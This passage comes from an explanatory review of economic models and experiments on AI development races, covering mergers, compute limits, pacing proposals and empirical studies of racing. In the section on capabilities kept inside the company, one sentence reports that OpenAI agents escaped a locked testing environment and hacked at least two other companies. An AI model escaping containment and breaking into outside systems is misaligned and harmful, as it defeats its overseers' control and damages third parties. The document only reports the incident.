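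In Polborn's model, by contrast, when the prize is small compared with the loss, a merger that reduces three developers to two makes the race slightly more dangerous, unless it removes the most reckless one. Only a merger of all the developers would remove the danger, since the last one would have no reason to take risks. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can raise welfare. Dziuda suggested to UChicago Harris that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

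Neither Polborn nor Gan includes prices, so their models can't be used to weigh greater safety against what customers would lose from a monopoly. Competition may also encourage safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider and the competing firms downstream of it. Competition gives these firms a reason to invest more in safety, but it also reduces the profits that pay for the investment, so total investment may fall.

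Competition doesn't always make firms hurry. Choi and colleagues compare competing firms with firms that maximize their joint profit. Competing firms may deploy too early to be first, but they may also wait to learn from a rival's experience, so that too few enter. In principle, a merger would remedy both problems, but a regulator that expected firms only to deploy too early could misjudge the merger's effects.

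### Limits on compute

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, where reaching AGI is still worthwhile, more resources make AGI safer because firms can do more safety work alongside their research, but above that number they make it more dangerous.

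A limit on compute would therefore slow development in both cases but lower the risk only in a crowded industry. With few firms, it could make AGI arrive later and be more dangerous. A regulator would need to know whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number, which depends on how much the firms themselves value the prize and how bad they consider the catastrophe.

Gan's common rule limits the share of compute that labs may use for capability research but not their total compute, so they can still sell the rest to customers. Moderate limits of this kind add little time, because a slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches each stage. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to only 22. To lengthen it by a full year, the labs would have to cut the share to 7.7%.

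In Polborn's main model, the only downside of a more powerful technology for its developer is the added risk. If more power also costs money, a large enough marginal cost can prevent developers from dropping all restrictions, even when a small advantage is decisive. A tax on compute might have this effect, but it would need to affect the most eager developer, since restraining only the others wouldn't lower the risk.

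### One cautious developer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety first can improve welfare in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, such a project would provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. A private firm that convincingly committed to caution could have a similar influence, because its rivals would then slow down too, and all of them might be better off.

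Gan finds a much weaker effect. If one of three labs cuts its research to 0.06%, the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three followed that limit. A new public project would probably achieve less than an existing lab that slows down, because it would join three labs that were all still racing.

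Rivals may even speed up in response to another lab's restraint. Their chance of winning has improved, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe and so a reason to be careful. But with fewer serious competitors, a little more speed also changes their odds by more. For a small act of restraint among otherwise equal labs, Gan shows that caution prevails only if

$$\frac{V}{B}>N(N-2).$$

One lab's example is less likely to spread when there are more labs. For it to spread among three labs, the prize must be worth more than three times each lab's stake, and the ratio in Gan's baseline is exactly three. Among five labs, the prize must be worth more than 15 times the stake.

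In Polborn's model, a cautious project would barely improve safety, because the risk depends on the least careful developer. A project with strict restrictions would also have too little power to threaten the others' chance of winning. In that model, a public project helps only if it replaces the most reckless developer or removes that developer's hope of a prize.

### Publishing every finding

Gan's other way to slow the race is to have every lab publish its capability findings immediately, so that all labs work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. A lab that does more research then moves every lab's arrival date by the same amount and doesn't improve its own odds. Its research also raises the danger from the whole shared frontier, so the lab weighs all of that danger against its own benefit from arriving sooner. The hurdle falls to $r$, as under the common rule, without direct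 limits on research.

Gan describes this as an ideal case. If labs delay publication, the discoverer has a head start until it publishes, which brings back part of the race. Labs may also keep some work private. Published findings reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

The model also leaves out what labs spend on research and counts only how research changes the timing and the danger. Earlier models of imitation suggest that firms may stop paying for discoveries they have to give away. Full publication could then slow development for a different reason, and it could also reduce safety research if the prize funded it.

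### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

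The accord calls for four layers of control at each company. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team makes sure these controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator examines the company, and an independent committee of its board oversees the results. The accord does not settle whether governments should later turn these steps into law. It contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

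The signatories understood it differently from some of its supporters. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a prominent advocate of slower development, called it only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because being faster would benefit a lab as much as before. The accord could still make the race safer by increasing safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Part of the benefit would disappear because the labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, taking the compute from customers. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

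Audits might also make safety research more productive. If it were 25% more productive and labs kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing labs would respond by raising their research share to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. In cases like this, Gan finds that faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

A fall from 75% to 54% would still be a large improvement from a one-page agreement, if the companies kept to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals, and that there is little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long run. Gan's model assumes the higher safety share and doesn't include a reason for a lab to choose it.

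The model includes no auditors or boards, so it may also understate the accord's effect. If an outside evaluator found a dangerous flaw and the company delayed its next AI model to fix it, the accord would affect speed. Turning the four layers into law would make such findings harder to ignore, but a lab that passed the audit could still choose its own pace. Limiting that pace would also require competitors to agree, and Gan notes that even the regular meetings on safety standards that the accord calls for may raise antitrust concerns.

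## Whether AI racers can stop (2025–2026)

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories wanted these tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

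*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law that would let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next. Later that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*,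 2026).

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, but a company that would pause if its rivals did isn't in one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if other companies paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In several recent models, whether racers slow down without such an agreement depends mainly on whether a rival would notice a racer's restraint and respond to it.

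### Firms that can stop only once

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms, each developing a technology at full speed until it stops for good. A firm that stops keeps earning money from the technology it has, but its rival's further progress reduces those earnings. There is a risk of a shared disaster until both firms have stopped, and this risk may grow as the more advanced of their technologies improves.

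A little more development raises all of a firm's future profits by some percentage, but it also adds some risk of losing them all. If its rival isn't developing further, the firm should continue as long as the percentage gain is larger than the added risk. The discount rate doesn't matter, because the gain and the risk both apply to all future profits.

Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to find lower and upper limits on how far the technology advances. The lower limit is the point where a monopolist, a firm whose rival never got beyond its starting level, would stop. The upper limit is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it assumed that the rival would advance no further. That assumption is too optimistic while the rival is still developing, so it makes continuing look better than it is.

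The proof of the upper limit works backwards, like the argument about preemption in patent races. If both firms have reached the limit and one stops, the other sees that its rival is standing still and, by the definition of the limit, stops too. Each firm therefore knows that stopping will end the danger immediately. If it continues, it can't do better than it would against a rival that stood still, and even then stopping would be best. So neither firm goes past the limit. The same reasoning works for more than two firms, because each one that stops knows that the remaining firms will see it.

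The proof of the lower limit assumes that a more advanced rival never makes a firm's own progress less valuable in percentage terms. Under this assumption, the last firm still developing has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would. The two firms also would not stop at the same moment below the limit, because either would gain by continuing alone.

These limits don't make the race safe. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's profit depends on its own technology level $x_1$ and its rival's level $x_2$:

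$$e^{0.3x_1}\cdot\frac{e^{x_1}}{e^{x_1}+e^{x_2}}.$$

Each level takes one unit of time to reach, and the hazard at level $x$ is $0.2e^{0.4x}$. A monopolist would stop at a level of about 1.9, with a 44% chance of disaster by then. The upper limit is about 3.5, where the chance of disaster is 78%. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this case, both firms continue to the upper limit, even though they are rational and observe each other perfectly. If the firms always split the market equally, both would stop at about 1.0, with a 22% chance of disaster.

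When customers respond much more strongly to differences in technology, one firm stops earlier. Its rival then has most of the market and little to gain from further progress, so the rival also stops before the upper limit. The firm that stops first accepts a smaller market share in return for a shorter period of danger.

### When a rival notices late

If one firm stops first and its rival learns of this only after a delay, the rival keeps advancing in the meantime, which reduces the stopped firm's profits and prolongs the danger to both.

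In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time, say a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25. The discount rate is 0.1, and the hazard is 1 a year while either firm continues. The danger outweighs the gains from the start, so with perfect monitoring both firms would stop at once, and each firm's future profits would be worth 10 times its current yearly profit. If both race forever, each firm's future profits are worth only 1.18 times its current yearly profit. If one firm stops and its rival never notices, the figure for the firm that stopped is 0.74 times.

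Let $\omega$ be the rate at which a firm detects that its rival has stopped, so the average delay is $1/\omega$. Write $\alpha$ for the effect of a firm's own progress on its profit, $\beta$ for the effect of its rival's progress, $\lambda$ for the hazard and $r$ for the discount rate. Stopping first is better than racing forever if

$$\omega>\frac{r\alpha}{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}.$$

In the example the right side is 1/15, so the average delay has to be shorter than 15 years. That is a loose requirement, given that disaster would arrive after one year on average. At a delay of 15 years, the rival has only a 6% chance of noticing before disaster strikes, but that is enough because a joint stop is worth so much more than a race. With a longer delay, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes.

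With a shorter delay, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping, but each would rather stop second, so they are in a war of attrition. If the average delay is a tenth of a year, a firm gains 0.63 times its yearly profit by stopping second. Joint racing costs each firm 7.5 times its yearly profit per year, so holding out for a month costs about as much as the firm could gain by stopping second. Fudenberg and Koh show that with fast detection, the firms' average overshoot of the upper limit is about the same size as the delay.

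### Doubting that the rival will ever stop

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival irrational, but a company that thought the technology was safe would behave the same way. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the example above, assuming each firm thinks its rival is rational with some probability.

| Average delay | Every equilibrium is a race to disaster if this probability is below | Racing forever is ruled out as an equilibrium if it is above |
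|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1.25 years | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% |

Between the two thresholds, rational firms could stop together at an agreed moment, but neither would stop first, so racing forever is also an equilibrium. Above the higher threshold, stopping first is worthwhile, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever if they trust each other enough. With a delay of two years and a 50% chance that the rival is rational, the probability that they race forever is at most 4.4%.

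Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can make it easier or harder for firms to stop. Stopping first becomes more attractive, because the rival responds sooner. But a firm also loses less by breaking an agreement to stop together and continuing until it sees that its rival has stopped. If each firm thinks its rival is 8.3% likely to be rational, they can stop together when the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 years. That agreement breaks down if the delay is shorter, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about seven months.

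The firms need so little trust here because the danger is extreme. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, with a delay of two years, every equilibrium would be a race to disaster unless each firm saw at least a 38% chance that its rival was rational.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Amodei proposes that companies develop more slowly, not that they stop for good. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, allows for this by letting each of two firms choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. There is danger only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, and that danger continues even during a pause. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, the danger comes only from further development.

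Profit depends on capability as in the previous example, except that $\alpha$ is now larger than $\beta$ by assumption, so joint progress benefits both firms. Suppose they start level, exactly at the edge of what is safe. If both pace, advancing at speed $g$ forever, their profits grow at the rate $g(\alpha-\beta)$ without risk. If both race, profits grow at the full rate $\alpha-\beta$, but the firms face the hazard $\lambda$. Pacing is at least as good for both if

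$$\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}\ge\frac{1}{r+\lambda-(\alpha-\beta)},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda\ge(1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

If the hazard rises as the firms get further ahead of safety, $\lambda$ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising one does. With $g=0.5$ and $\alpha-\beta=0.02$, pacing is better when the effective hazard is at least 1% per unit of time.

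This condition compares two outcomes in which both firms do the same thing, so it doesn't show whether a firm would keep pacing. The table shows what a firm's future is worth, in months of current profit, if both firms had to choose one speed forever. It uses a month as the unit of time, with $\alpha$ at 0.10, $\beta$ at 0.08, a discount rate of 0.05 and a hazard of 3% a month.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
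|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 25 | 9.1 |
| Firm races | 50 | 16.7 |

Firms that had to choose in this way would both race, although each would prefer that both pace. But when they can see each other and change speed at any time, a firm that speeds up can expect only about 16.7 instead of 50, because its rival starts racing too. That is less than the 25 it can expect from continuing to pace.

There are three ranges of effective hazard with different equilibria:

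| Effective hazard | Equilibria | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing, with no permanent pacing | Below 1% a month |
| From there to $(1-g)\alpha$ | Both racing and pacing | 1% to 5% |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Pacing, but not racing at all times | Above 5% |

The lower cutoff equals the one in the payoff condition because either firm can secure at least the value of joint racing by starting to race. The upper cutoff depends on $\alpha$ alone. Above it, the leader would rather pace for a while even if its rival never slows down, since the leader determines the danger until the rival catches up. If $\alpha$ were 0.50 and $\beta$ 0.48, pacing would still be better for both firms at hazards above 1%, but racing would remain an equilibrium up to 25%. So the firms may need to coordinate over a much wider range of hazards when each loses almost as much from its rival's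 progress as it gains from its own.

In the middle range, one firm slowing down alone doesn't help if its rival expects to keep racing. Even if the firms coordinate on pacing, a firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up. If the lead is small enough and safety research isn't too far behind, the leader waits for the other firm and gives up its advantage.

Two firms that are level in the race won't always wait for safety research either. While they wait, their profits don't grow and the existing danger remains. In the example with a 3% hazard, they would pause together if safety research needed less than about 14 months to catch up. If it needed longer, they would race forever, even though they would have paced had they started at the edge of what is safe. Firms that would have kept an early agreement may therefore not keep one that comes too late.

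Faster safety research makes pacing easier, mainly because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If $g$ were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.2% and 1% a month, so racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 3%. The model treats $g$ as independent of AI capability. Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the risks from the weak AI models of that time. If he is right, developing AI too slowly could also slow safety research.

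### Capabilities kept inside the company

Firms cannot respond immediately to a rival's progress if the rival hides its best models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also includes a version in which a new capability becomes visible, earns money and creates danger only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret and build up a lead before its rival responds.

Firms cannot sustain pacing with any delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can sustain it with any delay if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. In the example, the delay can be up to 14 months if the hazard is 3% a month, but only up to about five or six weeks if it is 1.2%. In this version, racing is an equilibrium at every delay and hazard.

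Outside evaluators who report on internal models would shorten the delay, which supports Amodei's first step. Here, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, neither firm suspects that the other is unable to stop, so earlier information never makes restraint harder. Evaluators might therefore achieve less between companies that deeply distrust each other.

The assumption that internal AI models are harmless is doubtful. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios. If secret AI models are already dangerous, a firm that races in secret bears some of the risk before it earns anything, so it has less to gain than in the theoretical model. But its rival also faces a danger it can't see.

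### When a larger disaster deters nobody

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan argues that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on whether rivals deploy AGI. Let $q$ be the chance that AGI is safe, $V$ the prize, $F$ the cost of deploying it and $D$ each racer's loss in a disaster. If the loser receives a share $s$ of the prize, the two racers expect

$$\text{first to deploy: }(1-s)qV-(1-q)D-F,\qquad\text{other racer: }sqV-(1-q)D.$$

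The expected loss from a disaster cancels out, as in the last section's example. So if the loser gets less than half the prize, deploying first is better whenever $V$ is larger than $F/((1-2s)q)$. The table shows this threshold when $q=0.8$, the cost is 10 and the loser gets nothing.

| Loss of each racer in a disaster | Prize needed to deploy first | Prize needed for the deployer to expect a gain | Prize needed for both together to expect a gain |
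|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

If the prize is between the values in the second and third columns, a racer deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the suicide region. The range widens as the disaster gets worse, because it takes a larger prize to justify the danger, while the incentive to be first stays the same.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive if its rival also fears retaliation, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes. In Tan's model, a country that holds back from AGI has no such protection, because its rival deploys AGI anyway.

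This is the assumption on which Tan and Fudenberg and Koh part. Tan treats the rival's haste as given, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's models one firm's restraint can lead the other to hold back too. A small addition to Tan's model shows how much this matters. Suppose that if a racer holds back, its rival also does so with probability $z$, and both then get 0. With nothing for the loser, holding back is better if

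$$z>\frac{qV-F}{(1-q)D}.$$

With a prize of 30 and a loss of 100, the rival must be at least 70% likely to follow. If the loss is 1,000, 7% is enough. In this version, the size of the loss is irrelevant only when restraint has no influence on the rival. Tan's assumption is most plausible shortly before deployment, or when a racer can't show its rival that it has stopped.

A racer that believes it is more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of safe deployment at 80% and its rival's at 70%, it believes that deploying first reduces the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. If a disaster means a loss of 100, that reduction is worth 10, which is enough to cover the cost of 10, so the racer would deploy first however small the prize. It becomes more eager to get ahead the worse it expects a disaster to be.

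Tan considers requiring developers to deposit money that they would forfeit if they deployed an uncertified system. The deposit would have to be twice what each racer loses in a disaster to make a developer act in the interest of both, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay this for a global catastrophe. Sharing the prize would also work. The loser of the race would have to receive 40% of the prize in the example with a disaster loss of 100, and almost 49% with a loss of 1,000. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race while both sides are far from AGI, but to provoke a final sprint when one side sees that the other is about to deploy it.

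### A moratorium between states

Restraint can also reduce the danger directly if the careful side still has a chance of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that races and wins has a 15% risk of causing a disaster, while a state that pauses creates no risk. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. If there is a disaster, both states lose $C$.

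When the states are equally capable, a mutual pause becomes an equilibrium once $C$ is high enough. Above a second, higher threshold, each state pauses even if the other races. The table gives the results of Roussel and colleagues' formulas for the three cases they plot.

| Winner's advantage | Chance that a racing state beats an equal one that pauses | Both race if $C$ is below | Both pause if $C$ is above |
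|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 82% | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, both outcomes are equilibria, and the states would have to trust each other to pause. A pause is easier to reach when the winner's advantage is smaller or when it is less certain who will win.

If one state is ahead, it may pause while the other races. Suppose the leader would win 73% of the time if both made the same choice, with a winner's advantage of 1 and the same uncertainty as in the second row. When $C$ is between about 0.7 and 1.6, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, since it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races to catch up. Two equal states could already agree to pause at a $C$ of 0.8, so a wide gap between states isn't always safer.

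In this model, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence and win, and its system is then certain to be safe. A treaty imposing a moratorium on both states would give neither of them this prize, so it would be harder to justify by self-interest alone.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the possible harm more seriously, and they cite open letters, polls and the international AI safety summits. A 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. This evidence shows concern, but not whether a government considers a disaster twice or nine times as bad as victory is good, and the model's outcome depends on that ratio.

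### Waiting for somebody else to try it

When a disaster is survivable, a firm may wait to learn from its rival's mistakes. Choi and colleagues study two firms that can each deploy an AI system immediately or test it first and decide later. Deploying early wins a larger market share and shows whether the system is safe. A firm can withdraw an unsafe system but must pay for part of the harm. The more alike the two systems are, the more a rival learns from an early deployment.

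If early deployment loses money on average, it can only be worthwhile for what firms learn from it or for the lead it gives them. When private tests are perfectly reliable, firms learn nothing new by deploying early, and two firms maximizing their joint profit would both wait. Competing firms may still deploy early to get ahead. When tests are unreliable and the systems are very similar, joint profit may be highest if both firms deploy early, but each may prefer to let the other take the risk.

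For a given advantage from being first, the outcome depends on how likely the systems are to be unsafe. When this probability is fairly low, competing firms deploy too early. When it is higher, too few deploy. When it is higher still, both firms wait, whether they compete or cooperate. Greater danger therefore restrains firms in this model, unlike in Tan's, because a firm that waits can avoid its rival's losses.

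Sometimes each firm deploys early only because it expects the other to, and each would wait if it expected the other to wait. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. It can occur when a firm's own tests are more informative than its rival's experience, so the firm would learn little by letting the rival go first.

Choi and colleagues suggest aligning the firms' joint interest with the public's by making each developer liable for the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit. If a system is expected to bring its developer a profit of 1 and its customers a benefit of 3, the developer receives a quarter of the total benefit and should pay for a quarter of any harm. It then weighs benefit and harm in the same proportion as society does. Competing firms could still deploy too early to get ahead of each other. Governments can do little about the advantage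 of being first or the similarity of the systems, so Choi and colleagues think direct rules based on risk, such as the EU's AI Act, may be needed to prevent premature deployment.

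## Tests on companies, scientists, volunteers and AI agents

Races are hard to study because companies rarely reveal what they spend on each project, and nobody can rerun a race with one more competitor. But a few researchers have obtained detailed records of real competition, and others have run small races for money in the laboratory or online.

### Drug companies

Observers have often described drug discovery as a prime example of racing. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) tested this with more than 17 years of internal records from ten large drug companies. The records covered individual research programmes, which matters because a company's total budget combines programmes that face different rivals.

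If companies race, each should react when a rival changes its spending. Cockburn and Henderson found only a very weak correlation between companies' spending on the same kind of research, and it did not hold up once they allowed for scientific opportunities that attracted all the companies at once. Changes in the companies' spending were not correlated. A company's spending mostly followed its past spending, perhaps because it is expensive to expand or shrink a research programme quickly.

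Cockburn and Henderson also found that a company's research was more productive when its rivals' research went well, whereas in a winner-take-all race a rival's success should leave less to discover. They conclude that companies learned a lot from one another's results.

The main weakness of this test is that some racing models also predict little or no reaction. In the earlier example based on Beath and colleagues' model, a firm ignores its rival's speed when losing is worth a little over half the prize. If a rival's discovery helps a company's own research, losing is worth something, so the drug companies may have been near this point. The results are stronger evidence against extreme models in which competitors spend the whole value of the prize trying to win it. They don't show whether the industry does too much research, because Cockburn and Henderson had no measure of the research's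 value to society.

### Programmers in software contests

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) uses 2001 to 2007 records provided by TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, as something close to a natural experiment on the number of competitors. In each event, contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and they earned more points for a correct solution the sooner they submitted it.

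TopCoder divided the contestants, often several hundred, into "rooms" of at most 20 and ranked them within their room. All the rooms had the same problems, but some had fewer people, partly because some contestants did not turn up. The absent contestants made that decision before they knew the problems or their rivals. Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms that worked on the same problem and adjusted for the contestants' skill ratings. They counted each room's work on one problem as a contest, which gave them 9,661 contests over 645 problems.

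The table shows how the scores changed with each additional competitor.

| Type of problem | Average score in the room | Best score in the room |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| Problems from one field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems that combine several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The average score was 283, so going from 15 to 20 competitors lowered it by about 8%. The best score hardly changed, because each added competitor brought another chance of an excellent solution. That chance was worth more for problems that combined several fields, such as geometry and graph theory, and had no standard solution. But the gain of 2.2 points is uncertain, since it is smaller than the standard error of either estimate behind it.

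When the field grows from 15 to 20 racers, each racer's effort falls by about 13% under Loury's formula and rises by less than 1% under Lee and Wilde's. The lower scores fit Loury's prediction better, but they don't settle the disagreement, because in Lee and Wilde's model one racer's success stops the others, which didn't happen at TopCoder.

Boudreau and colleagues also had to infer effort from scores, since everyone had the same time. Only about a third of the contests offered cash, but the average score fell by a similar amount in those that didn't, so reputation may have been enough to motivate people. The most serious limitation is that 99% of the rooms had between 15 and 20 people. A contestant who already has 14 rivals may react very differently to one more than a company with a single rival would.

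### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists compete to be the first to work out a protein's three-dimensional shape. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, asked whether this competition makes their work worse. They used the Protein Data Bank, an archive with standard measures of each structure's quality, such as its resolution and how well it matches the data. Scientists also report when they take a sample to a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. As mattsclancy explains, these reports let Hill and Stein see whether many scientists were working on the same protein.

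In their model, each scientist decides whether to start a project and how long to work on it. Extra time improves the result but gives a rival more time to publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work. As predicted, structures with more scientific potential drew more competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality.

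Important proteins might be harder to study, so Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first. They found a weaker pattern among these scientists, but difficulty alone should have affected them just as much. This is good evidence that racing lowers quality, although nobody assigned the proteins at random. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of an extra rival, because a more promising protein offers a larger prize as well as attracting more competitors.

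The scientists rushed even though those who came second still got much of the reward. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), projects that came second were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers received 21% fewer citations. A large reward for second place may therefore not be enough to make racers careful.

Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures produced since 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. This problem is much milder than the disasters in models of AI races, because other scientists can redo a poor structure.

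### Volunteers in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments let researchers control the prize, the costs and what the racers know. The most direct test of the multi-step models is Zizzo's patent race experiment, in which leaders did not outspend followers who were slightly behind.

*To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu, 2025) tested whether people search less when others can use their discoveries. Groups of four looked for treasures hidden in clusters of three under 5% of the hexagons on a board. The first treasure found in each cluster was worth 320 points and the other two 80 each, while each search cost between 5 and 35 points. In one version, only the finder of the first treasure could use its location to look for the other two, while in the other, everyone could.

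Lampert and colleagues' formula implies that players should search about 17% less for first treasures when everyone can use the location, but players searched more overall in that version. They suggest that people give too little weight to rare events. First treasures were rare, so the promise of exclusive rights to the rest of the cluster did little to motivate the search.

The result suggests that sharing discoveries may discourage research less than the models of imitation predict. Some earlier experiments also found that protection reduced innovation, while others found little or no effect. But the players in this game could find many small treasures and learned at once whether a search had succeeded, so they got much more practice than a company that spends years pursuing one large prize.

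### Volunteers in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, describes an online race based on the game of Han and colleagues. The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other company.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Choosing unsafe development also earned a player 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival did. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

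A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who tied faced the same risk, but players who lost the race faced none.

The table shows the points players could expect to earn if each made the same choice in every round. The last column shows how often people chose unsafe development after the first round.

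| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | One unsafe, one safe | Actual unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | 109 and 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 49 and 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 12 and 5 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, the unsafe choice earns more whatever the rival does. At 60% or 90%, a player limited to these two plans does best by matching the rival, much like the earlier case of two firms that each race only because the other does. At 90%, two players who always chose safe development would earn more than eight times as much as two who never did, yet people made the unsafe choice more than half the time.

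The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups and found no difference. They had also planned to test whether people who took more risks in a separate gamble would make more unsafe choices in the race, and found that these people didn't. They added the 10% group later. Their main conclusions come from analyses they had not planned.

In these analyses, the rival's last choice was the best predictor of a player's next choice. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, the player's odds of doing the same were 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Some of this may only reflect general differences between pairs. In an analysis that allowed for those differences, players who had just chosen safe development had about one-third higher odds of switching to unsafe development if the rival had chosen it, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance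 (p = 0.057).

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (p = 0.048), but this effect was no longer significant when the researchers excluded the player's first choice (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, each step behind seemed to lower the odds slightly.

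Even a clear effect would be hard to interpret because losers faced no setback. A player who expected to lose could collect an extra 1.4 points per round at no risk by choosing unsafe development, so some players who were behind may have been collecting the extra points rather than trying to catch up. In real AI development, by contrast, a company that cuts safety can cause harm whether or not it wins.

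The experiment tests how people respond to a competitor's risk-taking. It can't show how often they would have made the unsafe choice without a rival, because everyone had one. It also doesn't test how people behave when one player can ruin everybody, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

### AI agents in the same race

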